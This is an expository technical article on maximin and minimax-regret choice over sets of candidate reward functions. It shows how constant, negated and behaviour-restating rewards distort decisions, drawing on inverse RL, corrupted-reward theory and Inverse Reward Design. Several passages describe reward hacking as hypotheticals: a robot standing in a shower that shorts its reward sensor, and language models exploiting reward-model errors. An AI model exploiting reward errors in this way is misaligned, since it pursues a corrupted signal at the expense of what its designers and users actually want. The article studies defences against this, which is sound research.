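# Negated and Constant Rewards in Worst-Case Choice under Value Uncertainty

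## Worst-case choice over possible rewards, and where degenerate ones come from

A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, a designer normally supplies one reward function. The agent then searches for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible. The expected total is the policy's return. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, worth 1, 2 and 3, and its policy is a list of rooms to clean. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen returns 4. More generally, the return is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, usually with later rewards discounted. Doubling every reward or changing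 its sign therefore does the same to every return.

Often nobody can write down the right reward function. A full specification needs a number for every state and action, and people find it very hard to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*). A designer can instead keep a set of candidate functions, the admitted set. Regan and Boutilier write that such a set can come from bounds that a user or expert sets in advance, the user's answers to questions, or observations of what the user does. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a related term, the feasible set, for all the reward functions that remain equally plausible given the feedback. A designer can admit the whole feasible set or prune it first.

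### Two worst-case rules

Suppose an agent must carry out one of three plans, A, B or C, and cannot randomize among them. Under the true reward function, the plans return 10, 4 and 0. Each plan leads to one outcome, so these are also the utilities of the three outcomes. The agent does not know which reward function is true, and it also considers a second one possible, under which the plans return 2, 5 and 4.

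Maximin picks the policy whose lowest return across the admitted set is highest. Writing J(π, R) for the return of policy π under reward function R, the rule is:

max over π of [ min over R of J(π, R) ]

Plan A's worst return is 2, plan B's is 4 and plan C's is 0, so maximin picks B.

Minimax regret works with shortfalls instead. The regret of a policy under R is the gap between the best return anyone could get under R and the return the policy actually gets. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

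min over π of [ max over R of ( max over π′ of J(π′, R) − J(π, R) ) ]

Under the true reward function, plans A, B and C have regrets of 0, 6 and 10. Under the rival, their regrets are 3, 0 and 1. Their maximum regrets are therefore 3, 6 and 10, so A is the minimax regret choice.

The two rules disagree here partly because no policy returns more than 5 under the rival reward function, so A's low return there is only partly due to A itself. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret for about this reason. It penalises a policy under a given reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function, whereas maximin tends towards very conservative choices. Minimax regret also guarantees that, whichever admitted reward function is true, no policy beats the chosen one by more than the computed maximum regret. A third option is to put probabilities on the candidates and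 maximise the average return. Lazzati and Metelli take the worst case instead because their setting supplies a set of candidates and no distribution over it.

Worst-case choice is currently used to train language models. Developers commonly fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses and then train the language model to score well on it, which can lead the language model to exploit the reward model's errors. One defence is to train several reward models and give each response the lowest score that any of them assigns. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspect response highly while two flag it. The worst-case rule uses only the lowest of the ten scores. This is somewhat stricter than maximin over whole policies, because the lowest score can come from a different model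 for each response. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes the worst case over a far larger set, which contains every reward function that has a given correlation with a proxy reward, measured on the behaviour of a reference policy.

In all of these a single member can settle the choice, so it matters a great deal which members are in the set.

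### Shifting and rescaling

Some reward functions differ only in notation. Adding 3 to each return in the example changes 10, 4, 0 to 13, 7, 3, and doubling the original returns gives 20, 8, 0. In both cases, Plan A is still best and C still worst. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds generally for tasks that run forever with discounting. If γ is the discount factor, adding c to the reward of every state gives every policy an extra c + cγ + cγ² + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). Multiplying by a positive number changes the units, like converting dollars to cents.

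This lets Amin and Singh choose one representative for each family of equivalent reward functions by subtracting the minimum and then dividing by the range. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Constant functions can't be divided this way because their range is zero, so they represent all of them with the zero function.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy when a task can end early. Suppose an agent receives a small negative reward for every step until it reaches a goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that if a constant raises each step's reward to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal, since reaching it would end the rewards. The constant is sure to leave the ranking of policies unchanged only when all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Even when each function's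 ranking is unchanged, the maximin choice can change, because maximin compares returns across reward functions. For example, adding 100 to the rival's returns alone switches the choice from B to A.

### Three kinds of degenerate reward

Multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves its ranking of options, but a multiplier of zero makes all options equal and a negative one reverses the ranking. Zero and negative multipliers account for two of the three kinds of degenerate reward.

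A reward is constant if every policy has the same return under it. The standard case is a reward of zero everywhere. Because the definition concerns returns, a flat +1 per step is not constant in a task that the agent can prolong. Skalse and colleagues call constant rewards trivial, and they define the term relative to an environment and a set of policies.

A negated reward reverses another reward function's ranking of all policies. For a reward R, the simplest example is −R, but any negative multiple of R, with or without a shift, has the same effect. The problem comes from admitting both R and its negation as possible rewards, as neither is defective on its own.

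The third kind restates observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example that assigns 1 to whatever action the person takes in a given state and 0 to any other action. This function explains the behaviour perfectly but adds no information to it. One reason to learn a reward function rather than copy the person is to let the agent do better than the person did. That is impossible under this function because the person's actions already receive the maximum reward.

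If someone has watched the person carry out plan A, the example looks like this:

| Reward function | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Rival | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negated | −10 | −4 | 0 |
| Restates the choice of A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row gets the best plan right. But if A becomes impossible, it is constant over the two plans that are left.

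A reward function can be constant in one environment and not in another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Its method treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In the test case, a robot crosses a grid of terrain. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the deployment map is 5% lava, which the designer never considered. A reward function that only penalises lava is constant on the training map, where every route returns zero. On the deployment map it distinguishes routes that cross lava from routes that avoid it, which is the most important distinction in the task. A designer who had discarded this reward function as degenerate would have lost the penalty for crossing lava.

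When the training maps contain no lava, the lava term in the reward function is constant whether its weight is positive or negative, so every weight leads to the same behaviour. Training therefore cannot show whether stepping in lava should be rewarded or penalised. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case over sampled reward functions, and it learned to avoid lava. They concede that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Liu and colleagues face the same problem because their correlation constraint does not restrict rewards where the reference policy never goes, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low.

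### How they get into the set

Hardly anyone puts a constant or a negated reward into the set on purpose. They come in with ordinary modelling choices.

The oldest source of degenerate rewards is learning from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) opened the field with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which works out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. In every state, the observed action must do at least as well as each alternative. Zero reward meets this condition because every action ties, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with noticing first. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero solution degenerate because it makes every other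 policy optimal too. The restating reward also meets the condition, since the observed policy earns 1 at every step and no policy can earn more.

Each new demonstration removes reward functions from the feasible set, but the zero reward function satisfies every constraint, so Amin and Singh find that it remains after any sequence of experiments. They add that this is partly unavoidable, because a person who truly did not care could behave in any way, including exactly like someone who cared a lot. A method guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore misread some people who are not indifferent.

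Constant rewards also satisfy the constraints that come from comparisons, because these use the same inequality. In Lazzati and Metelli's catalogue of feedback types, a preference for one course of events over another means that the first has at least as high a return as the second. For the three plans, "A is at least as good as B" and "B is at least as good as C" both hold whether the returns are 10, 4, 0 or 0, 0, 0. Allowing for imperfect demonstrators loosens the constraint further. If it requires only that the person came within some tolerance t of the best possible return, then any reward function whose returns differ by no more than t satisfies it, whatever the person did.

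Negations tend to enter earlier, through the limits a designer sets before looking at any data. Armstrong and Mindermann let each reward lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so their set contains −R for every R in it. Shifting the range does not fix this. Lazzati and Metelli keep rewards between 0 and 1 in tasks of fixed length, where 1 − R is always available and reverses the ranking just as −R does. Only bounds that differ between states or actions, reflecting some knowledge of which are better, can break the symmetry. A probability distribution centred on zero has the same symmetry. In one experiment in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), each robust set consists of five reward functions drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero, which makes R and −R equally likely draws. Five draws will almost never include both R and −R, but a set of all rewards above some probability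 density would contain −R for every R in it.

Data can remove these negations if the designer knows how the person's behaviour relates to their reward function. If the person reliably picks the best plan and picks A, the designer can rule out the returns −10, −4, 0. The last source of negations is uncertainty about how behaviour relates to reward. A common model has people choose each option with probability proportional to e^(βR), where β is the rationality coefficient. The person picks A about 95% of the time both with β = 0.5 and the true returns and with β = −0.5 and the negated returns, because only the product βR enters the formula. So a designer who leaves the sign of β open also admits the negation of every reward function that fits the data.

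Less obviously, leaving the size of β open also lets the set include reward functions arbitrarily close to constant. Returns of 0.1, 0.04 and 0 with β = 50 give the same choices again, and so do smaller returns with a proportionally larger β. Yet an exactly constant reward function would predict an even split between the plans.

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any link between reward and behaviour, so every reward function fits the observed behaviour under some link. The zero reward fits if the person acts from fixed habit, the restating reward fits if the person greedily takes the best immediate reward, and the negation of the restating reward fits if the person greedily takes the worst. They prove that observation alone cannot separate a person's reward function from the person's rationality. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts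 and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions usually fit equally well even with a fixed behaviour model and unlimited data.

An admitted set should contain the true reward function, because the guarantees of both rules hold only for members of the set. A larger set is more likely to contain it, but is also more likely to include rewards that make the decision meaningless. A constant reward gives the agent no basis for choosing, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that no policy can do its best for both a typical reward function and its inverse. For the three plans, a good set includes 10, 4, 0 and 2, 5, 4, which reflect a real disagreement about what matters, and excludes 0, 0, 0 and −10, −4, 0.

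## What each degenerate reward does to the decision

Under the true reward function R, the three plans A, B and C return 10, 4 and 0. If the designer admits only R and −R, plan A returns 10 or −10, plan B returns 4 or −4, and plan C returns 0 either way. The worst cases are −10, −4 and 0, so maximin picks C, the worst plan under R.

This happens because the lower of x and −x is never above zero, and only reaches zero when x does. With R and −R both in the set, maximin picks whichever plan's return is nearest zero. But where zero lies is a matter of notation. Subtracting 4 from all of R's returns changes the choice to B, and subtracting 10 changes it to A, though R ranks the plans the same way throughout:

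| Returns of A, B, C under R | Worst cases over R and −R | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | −10, −4, 0 | C |
| 6, 0, −4 | −6, 0, −4 | B |
| 0, −6, −10 | 0, −6, −10 | A |

The choice also depends on how the designer writes the negation. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, R becomes 1, 0.4 and 0, and its reversal, 1 − R, is 0, 0.6 and 1. The worst cases are now 0, 0.4 and 0, so the choice is B.

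Once −R is in the set, adding the rival from earlier, with returns of 2, 5 and 4, doesn't change the decision. All its returns are positive, so it doesn't set the worst case in any row of the table.

Replacing −R with −R/100 changes the worst cases to −0.1, −0.04 and 0, and maximin still picks C. The agent gives up a gain of 10 under R to avoid a loss of 0.1 under −R/100. This matters for designers who leave the rationality coefficient open, because they allow negations of every size.

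Minimax regret does better, but still not well. The regrets under R are still 0, 6 and 10, while under −R, where C is the best plan, they are 10, 4 and 0. The maximum regrets are 10, 6 and 10, so the rule picks B. Moving the zero point makes no difference, because regret is the difference between two returns under the same reward function.

If the agent may randomize, it can reduce the maximum regret to 5. A policy with an expected return of x under R has a regret of 10 − x under R and x under −R, and the larger of these is smallest when x is 5. The agent can achieve this by flipping a coin between A and C, or by carrying out B five times in six and A otherwise. Minimax regret treats these two lotteries as equally good because both have an expected return at the middle of R's range, even though the first carries out C, the worst plan under R, half the time and the second never does. Minimax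 regret is at least less sensitive to small negations. If the set contains −R/100 instead of −R, plan A's maximum regret is only 0.1, and the rule clearly favors A.

### Constant rewards

Now admit R and a constant reward under which every plan returns c. A plan's worst case is the lower of its return under R and c, so the constant works as a ceiling:

- At c = −1, every plan's worst case is −1 and all three tie.
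- At c = 4, the worst cases are 4, 4 and 0, so A and B tie.
- At c = 20, the worst cases are 10, 4 and 0, as if the constant were not there.

Adding a constant reward to the set caps every plan's worst case, which can turn a preference between two plans into a tie but can't reverse it. If one plan's worst case over the rest of the set is at least as high as another's, it remains so after the designer adds the constant. A constant is therefore less dangerous than a negation under maximin, though the agent then needs some way to break ties, and a bad one could still lead it to C.

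The harm from the zero reward depends on the signs of the other returns. If every plan's worst case is already negative, as it is when all the other rewards are negative, adding the zero reward changes nothing. If all the other returns are positive, every plan's worst case becomes zero, so all the plans tie.

Constants have no effect on minimax regret, because every regret under them is zero and adding a zero never raises a maximum.

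### Rewards that restate behaviour

A restating reward does harm if the person chose badly. Suppose they carried out B by mistake. The restating reward then gives the three plans 0, 1 and 0. The worst cases over R and this reward are also 0, 1 and 0, so maximin chooses B too.

Under minimax regret, the agent picks A here. The restating reward gives regrets of 1, 0 and 1, so the maximum regrets are 1, 6 and 10. But this choice depends on the units. If the restating reward gives 10 instead of 1 for copying the person, plan A's maximum regret rises to 10 and the agent picks B. The agent switches once the reward for copying exceeds 6, which is what it loses under R by choosing B over A.

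### Other decision rules

The first of three other rules to compare with these two is maximin over gains relative to a baseline. The designer subtracts the baseline's return from every plan's return under each reward function. With B as the baseline, R gives A, B and C gains of 6, 0 and −4. A constant reward gives every plan zero gain, so no plan's worst case can exceed zero. A and B tie at zero and C stays at −4. The rule now tests only whether a plan is at least as good as the baseline, instead of finding the best plan. A negation is more restrictive because any gain under R is a loss under −R, so only plans that match the baseline's return under R avoid a negative worst case.

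Under unanimity, one plan is better than another only if no admitted reward function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. If the set contains both R and −R, no two plans with different returns under R are comparable. Adding a constant reward function doesn't change any comparisons, because it ranks all plans equally. But under a stricter version that required every reward function to rank the better plan higher, a constant would prevent any plan from counting as better than another.

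Under expected value, R and −R cancel if they are equally probable, so the choice depends only on the other rewards in the set. If the set is R, −R and the rival, equally weighted, the agent picks B because B scores highest under the rival. If the set is only R and −R, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.2R, so the agent ranks the plans correctly.

| Rule | Constant reward | R and −R together | Restated behaviour |
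|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, raw returns | Caps every worst case at c | Picks the return nearest zero, wherever the designer put zero | Can favour the observed plan, depending on the zero point |
| Maximin, gains over a baseline | Caps every worst case at zero | Leaves only plans that match the baseline | Copies the person if their behaviour is the baseline |
| Minimax regret | No effect | Picks the return nearest the middle of R's range | Favours the observed plan if the units are large enough |
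| Unanimity | No effect | Makes plans with unequal returns incomparable | Lets no plan beat the observed one |
| Expected value | No effect on the ranking | Cancels at equal weights | Adds a bonus to the observed plan |

Minimax regret looks best on constants, and no rule in the table gets useful guidance from an evenly matched R and −R.

### When only shutdown is left

Under a baseline rule, a negated reward can stop the agent from doing anything, which is acceptable for some purposes. Jessica Taylor suggested such a rule for low-impact AI in the forum post *Minimax as an approach to reduced-impact AI* (2 April 2015, listed on GreaterWrong). Taylor's candidates are utility functions over whole outcomes, each of which gives immediate shutdown an expected utility of zero. The agent maximises the lowest expected utility across the candidates, so it acts only if no candidate's expected utility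 would fall below zero. Taylor noted that if the set contains both v and −v for some utility function v, the agent might be unable to do anything except shut down. Shutting down would at least not cause an expected loss under any candidate.

Under v and −v, the agent might not shut down, because the rule also permits any other option with the same expected v as shutdown. For example, if shutdown and plan B both have a return of 4, the agent could carry out A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6, since this lottery also has an expected return of 4. A designer who was counting on the agent to stay put could get a gamble between the best plan and the worst.

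If shutdown is equivalent to C, maximin can also make the agent shut down despite strong evidence for R. Suppose that before choosing, the agent receives a signal that indicates whether R or −R is the true reward function and is right 99% of the time. If the agent follows the signal, it carries out A when the signal indicates R and C when it indicates −R. When −R is true, the agent will then carry out A one time in a hundred, for an expected return of −0.1. Always choosing C guarantees zero, so under maximin the agent chooses C whatever the signal indicates. Even a perfect signal would only produce a tie, because no action returns more than zero under −R.

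If shutdown is equivalent to B, much weaker evidence is enough. Following a signal that is right 75% of the time gains 3.5 over the baseline if R is true and 1.5 if −R is true, so it is better than doing nothing under maximin. A negation can therefore make an agent permanently ignore evidence under one choice of baseline but only make it cautious under another. Following the same signal halves the maximum regret from 5 to 2.5, regardless of the baseline.

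### The price of a mirrored reward

A coin flip between A and C has a maximum regret of half the range, and no policy can do better against R and −R. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for agents that learn from rewards they can't fully trust. In one of their examples, the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands there. The robot sees only this reading, though the true reward for standing in the shower may be very low.

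In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The agent knows which combinations of true reward function and corruption function are possible, but not which one it faces. Their No Free Lunch theorem applies when any true reward function with values on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1 can be combined with any corruption function. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy.

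For the proof, take any environment with true reward function R. Let K(s, x) be the reward the agent observes in state s when the true reward there is x. Let G be the policy's expected true return over t rewards, and let M and m be the highest and lowest returns any policy gets in this environment.

1. Build a mirror environment in which the true reward function is 1 − R and the corruption function is K⁻(s, x) = K(s, 1 − x). The mirror is also possible, because everything on the grid is.
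2. In state s of the mirror, the agent observes K⁻(s, 1 − R(s)), which equals K(s, R(s)). This is exactly what it observes in the original, so any policy behaves identically in both.
3. At every step the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. A policy that returns G in the original therefore returns t − G in the mirror.
4. The best return in the mirror is t − m, which goes to the policy that does worst in the original.
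5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
6. M − m is the largest regret that any policy can have in the original. Choosing the original environment to make this as large as possible gives the theorem.

(The paper defines the return from step 0 but runs the proof from step 1. This changes the number of rewards by one and doesn't affect the argument.)

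If the shower reading is corrupt, the robot could cause a disaster by standing in the shower to optimise its observed reward. But if it bakes cakes instead, the cake reading might be corrupt and the shower reading right. More experience doesn't help, because the original and the mirror always produce the same observations.

The theorem assumes that every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, since under this assumption the observed reward has no connection to the true one. But the proof needs only the environment with the widest gap between best and worst returns, and its mirror. A designer could exclude nearly every corruption function and still face the same bound if that pair remained.

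### Trusted states

To make learning possible, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, so the observed reward there is always the true one. Their example is the lab where the agent was built, if its designers have made virtually sure that no corruption happens there. They also assume that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that observed rewards are always close to true ones, but all of their motivating examples violate this. In the shower example, the observed reward is at its maximum while the true reward may be close to zero.

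Step 1 of the proof fails if any state is safe. A safe state's corruption function must leave rewards unchanged, so K(s, x) = x, but the complete mirror of R would need it to turn x into 1 − x, so that mirror is impossible. Mirrors that reverse R only in a few risky states are still possible and can be nearly as bad.

Everitt and colleagues show this for an agent that has beliefs about which environment it is in and maximises expected true reward. They assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. After exploring, the agent settles in whichever state its beliefs favour. But in another possible environment with exactly the same observations, that state has the lowest true reward and some other state has the highest. Only two states need to be corrupt for this. With n risky states, the agent loses 1 − 1/n per step in the long run,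 which is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1 when n is ten. The result requires beliefs that end up favouring a single state, which some very uniform priors don't produce.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no independent way to check the reward it observes in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states whose rewards are each 0 or 1. The agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and it knows that at most one state is corrupt. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). The agent can exclude (1, 0), the negation of what it observed, because both states would have to be corrupt.

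The assumption removes the negation here and leaves two constants, which makes the example a good test of the rules above. Suppose the agent has to settle in one of the two states. Each has a worst case of zero, so maximin ranks them equally. An agent using minimax regret chooses the second, which has no regret because it is at least as good as the first under all three possibilities.

If each state also provides information about the other, and both indicate (0, 1), the constant rewards are ruled out too, since any other reward function would again require two corrupt states. More generally, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a safe state, or from more than 2q states, because most of those states must then be uncorrupted. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this holds for every state, and the agent can always travel between states, it can learn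 the whole reward function in a finite expected time. Its average regret then falls to zero.

A human supervisor who evaluates situations while the agent is back in the lab could meet the first condition. Stories about what people value could meet the second, because an agent can hear them in many places. Both still rely on the limit on corruption, because without it the agent can't tell a world with no corruption from a world where every state is corrupt in the same way.

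### Cancellation under symmetric beliefs

The No Free Lunch theorem involves no probabilities. An agent that instead averages over its beliefs can be unaffected by a mirrored pair. *All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) considers an agent with a proxy reward P that may differ from the true reward T by an error W, so that T = P + W. If the agent considers W and −W equally likely for every possible W, the errors cancel and the expected value of T is P. The agent then maximises P as if it were certain that P was the true reward.

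Suppose the proxy gives plans A, B and C returns of 10, 4 and 0, but the true returns might be 2, 5 and 4. The errors are then −8, 1 and 4. Symmetric beliefs give the opposite errors equal probability, and those would make the true returns 18, 3 and −4. These two possibilities average to 10, 4 and 0, so an agent that maximizes expected return picks A. Doubling the size of the errors wouldn't change this. Maximin over the same two possibilities picks B, whose worst case of 3 beats A's 2. Minimax regret picks A, which has a maximum regret of 3, compared with 15 for B.

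These mirror images are reflections around the proxy, whereas R and −R are reflections around zero. If the proxy is constant, the two kinds of reflection are equivalent, and the averaging agent has no preference among the plans.

Armstrong argues that people's beliefs about proxies are not symmetric. Goodhart's law, in its usual strong form, holds that pushing a proxy too far harms the objective it stands for. In Armstrong's example, a factory is supposed to make nails, but the agent's proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent would produce many pieces of metal and few nails. The mirror image of the true objective is twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails. Nobody expects a factory owner to want that, but symmetric beliefs give it the same probability as wanting nails.

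The expectation of harm can serve as a constraint that requires the true reward to be higher under some default policy than under the policy that maximises the proxy. In the three-plan example, let B be the default. The constraint holds under the returns 2, 5 and 4, where B beats A, but fails under 18, 3 and −4. Only the first possibility remains, so the agent picks B. The constraint can hold for an error W or for −W, but not for both, because the error must favour the default over the proxy's best policy, and reversing its sign reverses which policy it favours.

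This may achieve little. One commenter objected that the constraint applies only to the policy that maximises the proxy. If the error could be any function, the agent can switch to another policy that also scores very highly on the proxy, and knowing that the first was harmful provides no evidence about the second. Armstrong agrees that the agent would need information beyond this constraint to find a good reward function.

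The designer also cannot find the asymmetry by inspecting the reward functions. In a follow-up, *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong points out that the true reward and its mirror image are equally well defined given the proxy, since each is twice the proxy minus the other. Only knowledge of what people want can make the nail objective more plausible than its mirror image.

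## Setting the zero point and scale of the admitted rewards

Many of the choices so far have depended on where a reward function's zero lies or how large its units are, and data often don't determine either. If a person reliably picks the best plan, adding a constant to their reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change their choices. If they instead choose noisily, and the chance of preferring one option to another depends on the difference between their returns, a designer who knows the rationality coefficient can estimate the size of those differences from enough comparisons, but still can't tell where the zero lies.

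The zero point and scale don't affect which plan the agent chooses when there is only one candidate reward. If the agent maximises the average over several candidates, shifts still don't affect the choice, because adding 100 to one candidate's returns raises every plan's average by the same amount.

Rescaling one candidate's returns can change the expected-value choice. At equal weights, the true returns (10, 4, 0) and the rival's (2, 5, 4) average 6, 4.5 and 2, so the agent picks A. If the rival's returns were ten times larger, the averages would be 15, 27 and 20, and the agent would pick B. Multiplying a candidate's returns by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its weight by ten. Expected-value choice therefore needs the candidates' units to be comparable, but not their zeros. The same is true of minimax regret. Maximin needs both to be comparable, which requires information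 that the data don't contain.

### Choosing a zero

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their robot and discuss it in an appendix. In their method, the reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, such as how many grass cells it crosses, and the robot plans for the worst case over a sample of the weights it infers. They prove that adding a fixed amount to every trajectory's features does not affect the inference. However, it can change the plan.

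Their example has two actions. Subtract the second action's features from both, so that the second scores zero under every set of weights. The first action's score is now its advantage over the second. If even one sampled set of weights favours the second action, the first has a negative worst case and the robot takes the second. Subtracting the first action's features instead would tilt the choice the other way. Take plans A and B. Measured from B, plan A scores 6 under the true rewards and −3 under the rival, so B wins with zero. Measured from A, plan B scores −6 and 3, so A wins with zero. The zero of a feature encoding is typically arbitrary, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that worst-case planning has to compare rewards to something. They tried three baselines:

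- The initial state. Its features become zero, so all the candidates agree on its value. When the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is.
- The training feature counts. These are the average features the robot would collect by following the designer's reward function in the training environment. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce them.
- The log normalising constant. For each set of weights w, the designer subtracts log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ, where φ(ξ) stands for the features of trajectory ξ and the integral runs over all trajectories. What remains is the log probability that a noisy chooser with those weights would pick the trajectory.

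Subtracting the log normalising constant is almost the same as subtracting the best achievable return, because the log of a sum of exponentials is always a little above the largest exponent. The agent then comes close to minimising its maximum regret. For the three plans, the integral becomes a sum, and the constants are about 10.00 for the true rewards and 5.35 for the rival. The table gives each plan's worst case under several choices of zero.

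| Subtracted from each candidate's returns | A | B | C | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 0 | B |
| Return of plan A | 0 | −6 | −10 | A |
| Return of plan B | −3 | 0 | −4 | B |
| Return of plan C | −2 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Average return of the three plans | −1.67 | −0.67 | −4.67 | B |
| Log normalising constant | −3.35 | −6.00 | −10.00 | A |
| Best return (minimax regret) | −3 | −6 | −10 | A |

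The harm a constant reward does depends on the convention. If the baseline is one of the plans, a constant reward caps every worst case at zero. With plan C as the baseline, this makes B tie with C, although B is better under both other candidates. With the log normalising constant, a constant reward gives each of the three plans −log 3, or about −1.1. That is higher than every worst case in its row, so the constant reward changes none of them. It could still make two plans tie if a noisy chooser would pick each of them more than a third of the time under every other candidate.

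Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the three baselines before their main experiment, and the training feature counts did best. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps. Even when the map includes a new kind of terrain, the robot can usually find a route much like those it took in training. They expect the right baseline to vary with the situation. In a building with no familiar routes, a robot cannot reproduce its training behavior, so standing still may be a better default.

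The robot did better when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole trajectory, and this choice mattered more than the baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the stepwise method makes up for having only a limited sample of weights. It can use one set of weights that penalises lava and another that penalises grass, whereas the whole-trajectory method needs a single set that is the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

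### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran four versions of the main experiment, in which the robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid the lava that the designer never considered.

In two of them, the robot has features that directly indicate the terrain. One tests side effects, using a reward function that leaves out lava. The other tests reward hacking, using two sensors that agree about every cell in training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target.

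The remaining two versions are harder because the robot can't observe the terrain type directly. It sees 50 noisy numbers for each cell, and their distribution depends on what the cell contains. The designer either fits a reward function to these numbers by linear regression, using examples of dirt, grass and target, or trains a classifier on the three familiar terrains and assigns rewards to its output.

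Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava. It did so less often when it planned for the worst case over the inferred rewards than when it took the designer's reward function literally. Results were about as good with the regression as with terrain indicators. The classifier version was much harder for all the methods, partly because the robot is easily misled if the classifier mistakes even one lava cell for a target.

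The robot's caution depends as much on the baseline as on the worst-case rule. Training doesn't determine the sign of the lava weight, so some sampled weights reward lava and others penalise it. If the baseline is a route without lava, crossing lava is a loss under the weights that penalise it, so the robot avoids it. But the robot would stay on a baseline route through lava, by the two-action argument, because leaving the lava is a loss under the weights that reward it. The experiment supports worst-case planning with a sensible zero, which the designers could choose here because they knew what ordinary behaviour looked like.

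### Rewards of unlimited size

Minimax regret avoids the problem of setting the zero point but has a serious problem with scale. If a reward function explains a demonstration of optimal behaviour, so does the same function multiplied by a thousand. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which this makes the rule useless. An expert takes action 1 in the starting state of one environment. The agent knows only that the expert behaved optimally, and must act in a second environment with the same states and actions, where the actions lead to different states.

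Suppose the agent always takes action 1, which in the new environment keeps it in the starting state. One feasible reward function is 0 in that state and k everywhere else. It fits the demonstration because it is constant in the expert's environment, so every policy there is optimal under it. In the new environment, the agent misses out on k at every step after the first, a regret of γk/(1 − γ), or 9k when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

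Suppose instead that the agent always takes action 2. Another feasible reward function gives a reward of k for action 1 in the starting state, and k in one other state that action 2 doesn't lead to. The regret is now k/(1 − γ), or 10k. Under the same reward function, the regret of any randomised policy also grows in proportion to k. The demonstration doesn't limit k, so every policy has an infinite worst-case regret and therefore counts as a solution.

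The three plans give the same result without a change of environment. Suppose the set contains every positive multiple k of the true rewards and of the rival. Plan A's regret is then 3k under the rival, while B's and C's are 6k and 10k under the true rewards. Since k has no upper limit, neither do these regrets. Maximin also fails, because none of the returns is negative, so shrinking a reward function towards zero brings every plan's worst case down to zero and all three plans tie.

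### What a box decides

The usual remedy is to bound the rewards, for example by requiring each one to lie between −1 and 1. This makes every regret finite, but it doesn't solve maximin's problem with small rewards, because the bounds still allow the zero reward and every reward close to it.

A box also determines how much the candidates' disagreements count. Suppose the designer admits every shifted or rescaled version of the true rewards and of the rival, provided its returns stay between 0 and 10. Minimax regret then depends only on the version of each with the largest scale. The true returns already fill the range, but the rival's stretch from 2, 5 and 4 to 0, 10 and 6.67. This turns a minor disagreement about plan A into the largest the box allows, raising A's maximum regret from 3 to 10. B's stays at 6, so the agent switches from A to B.

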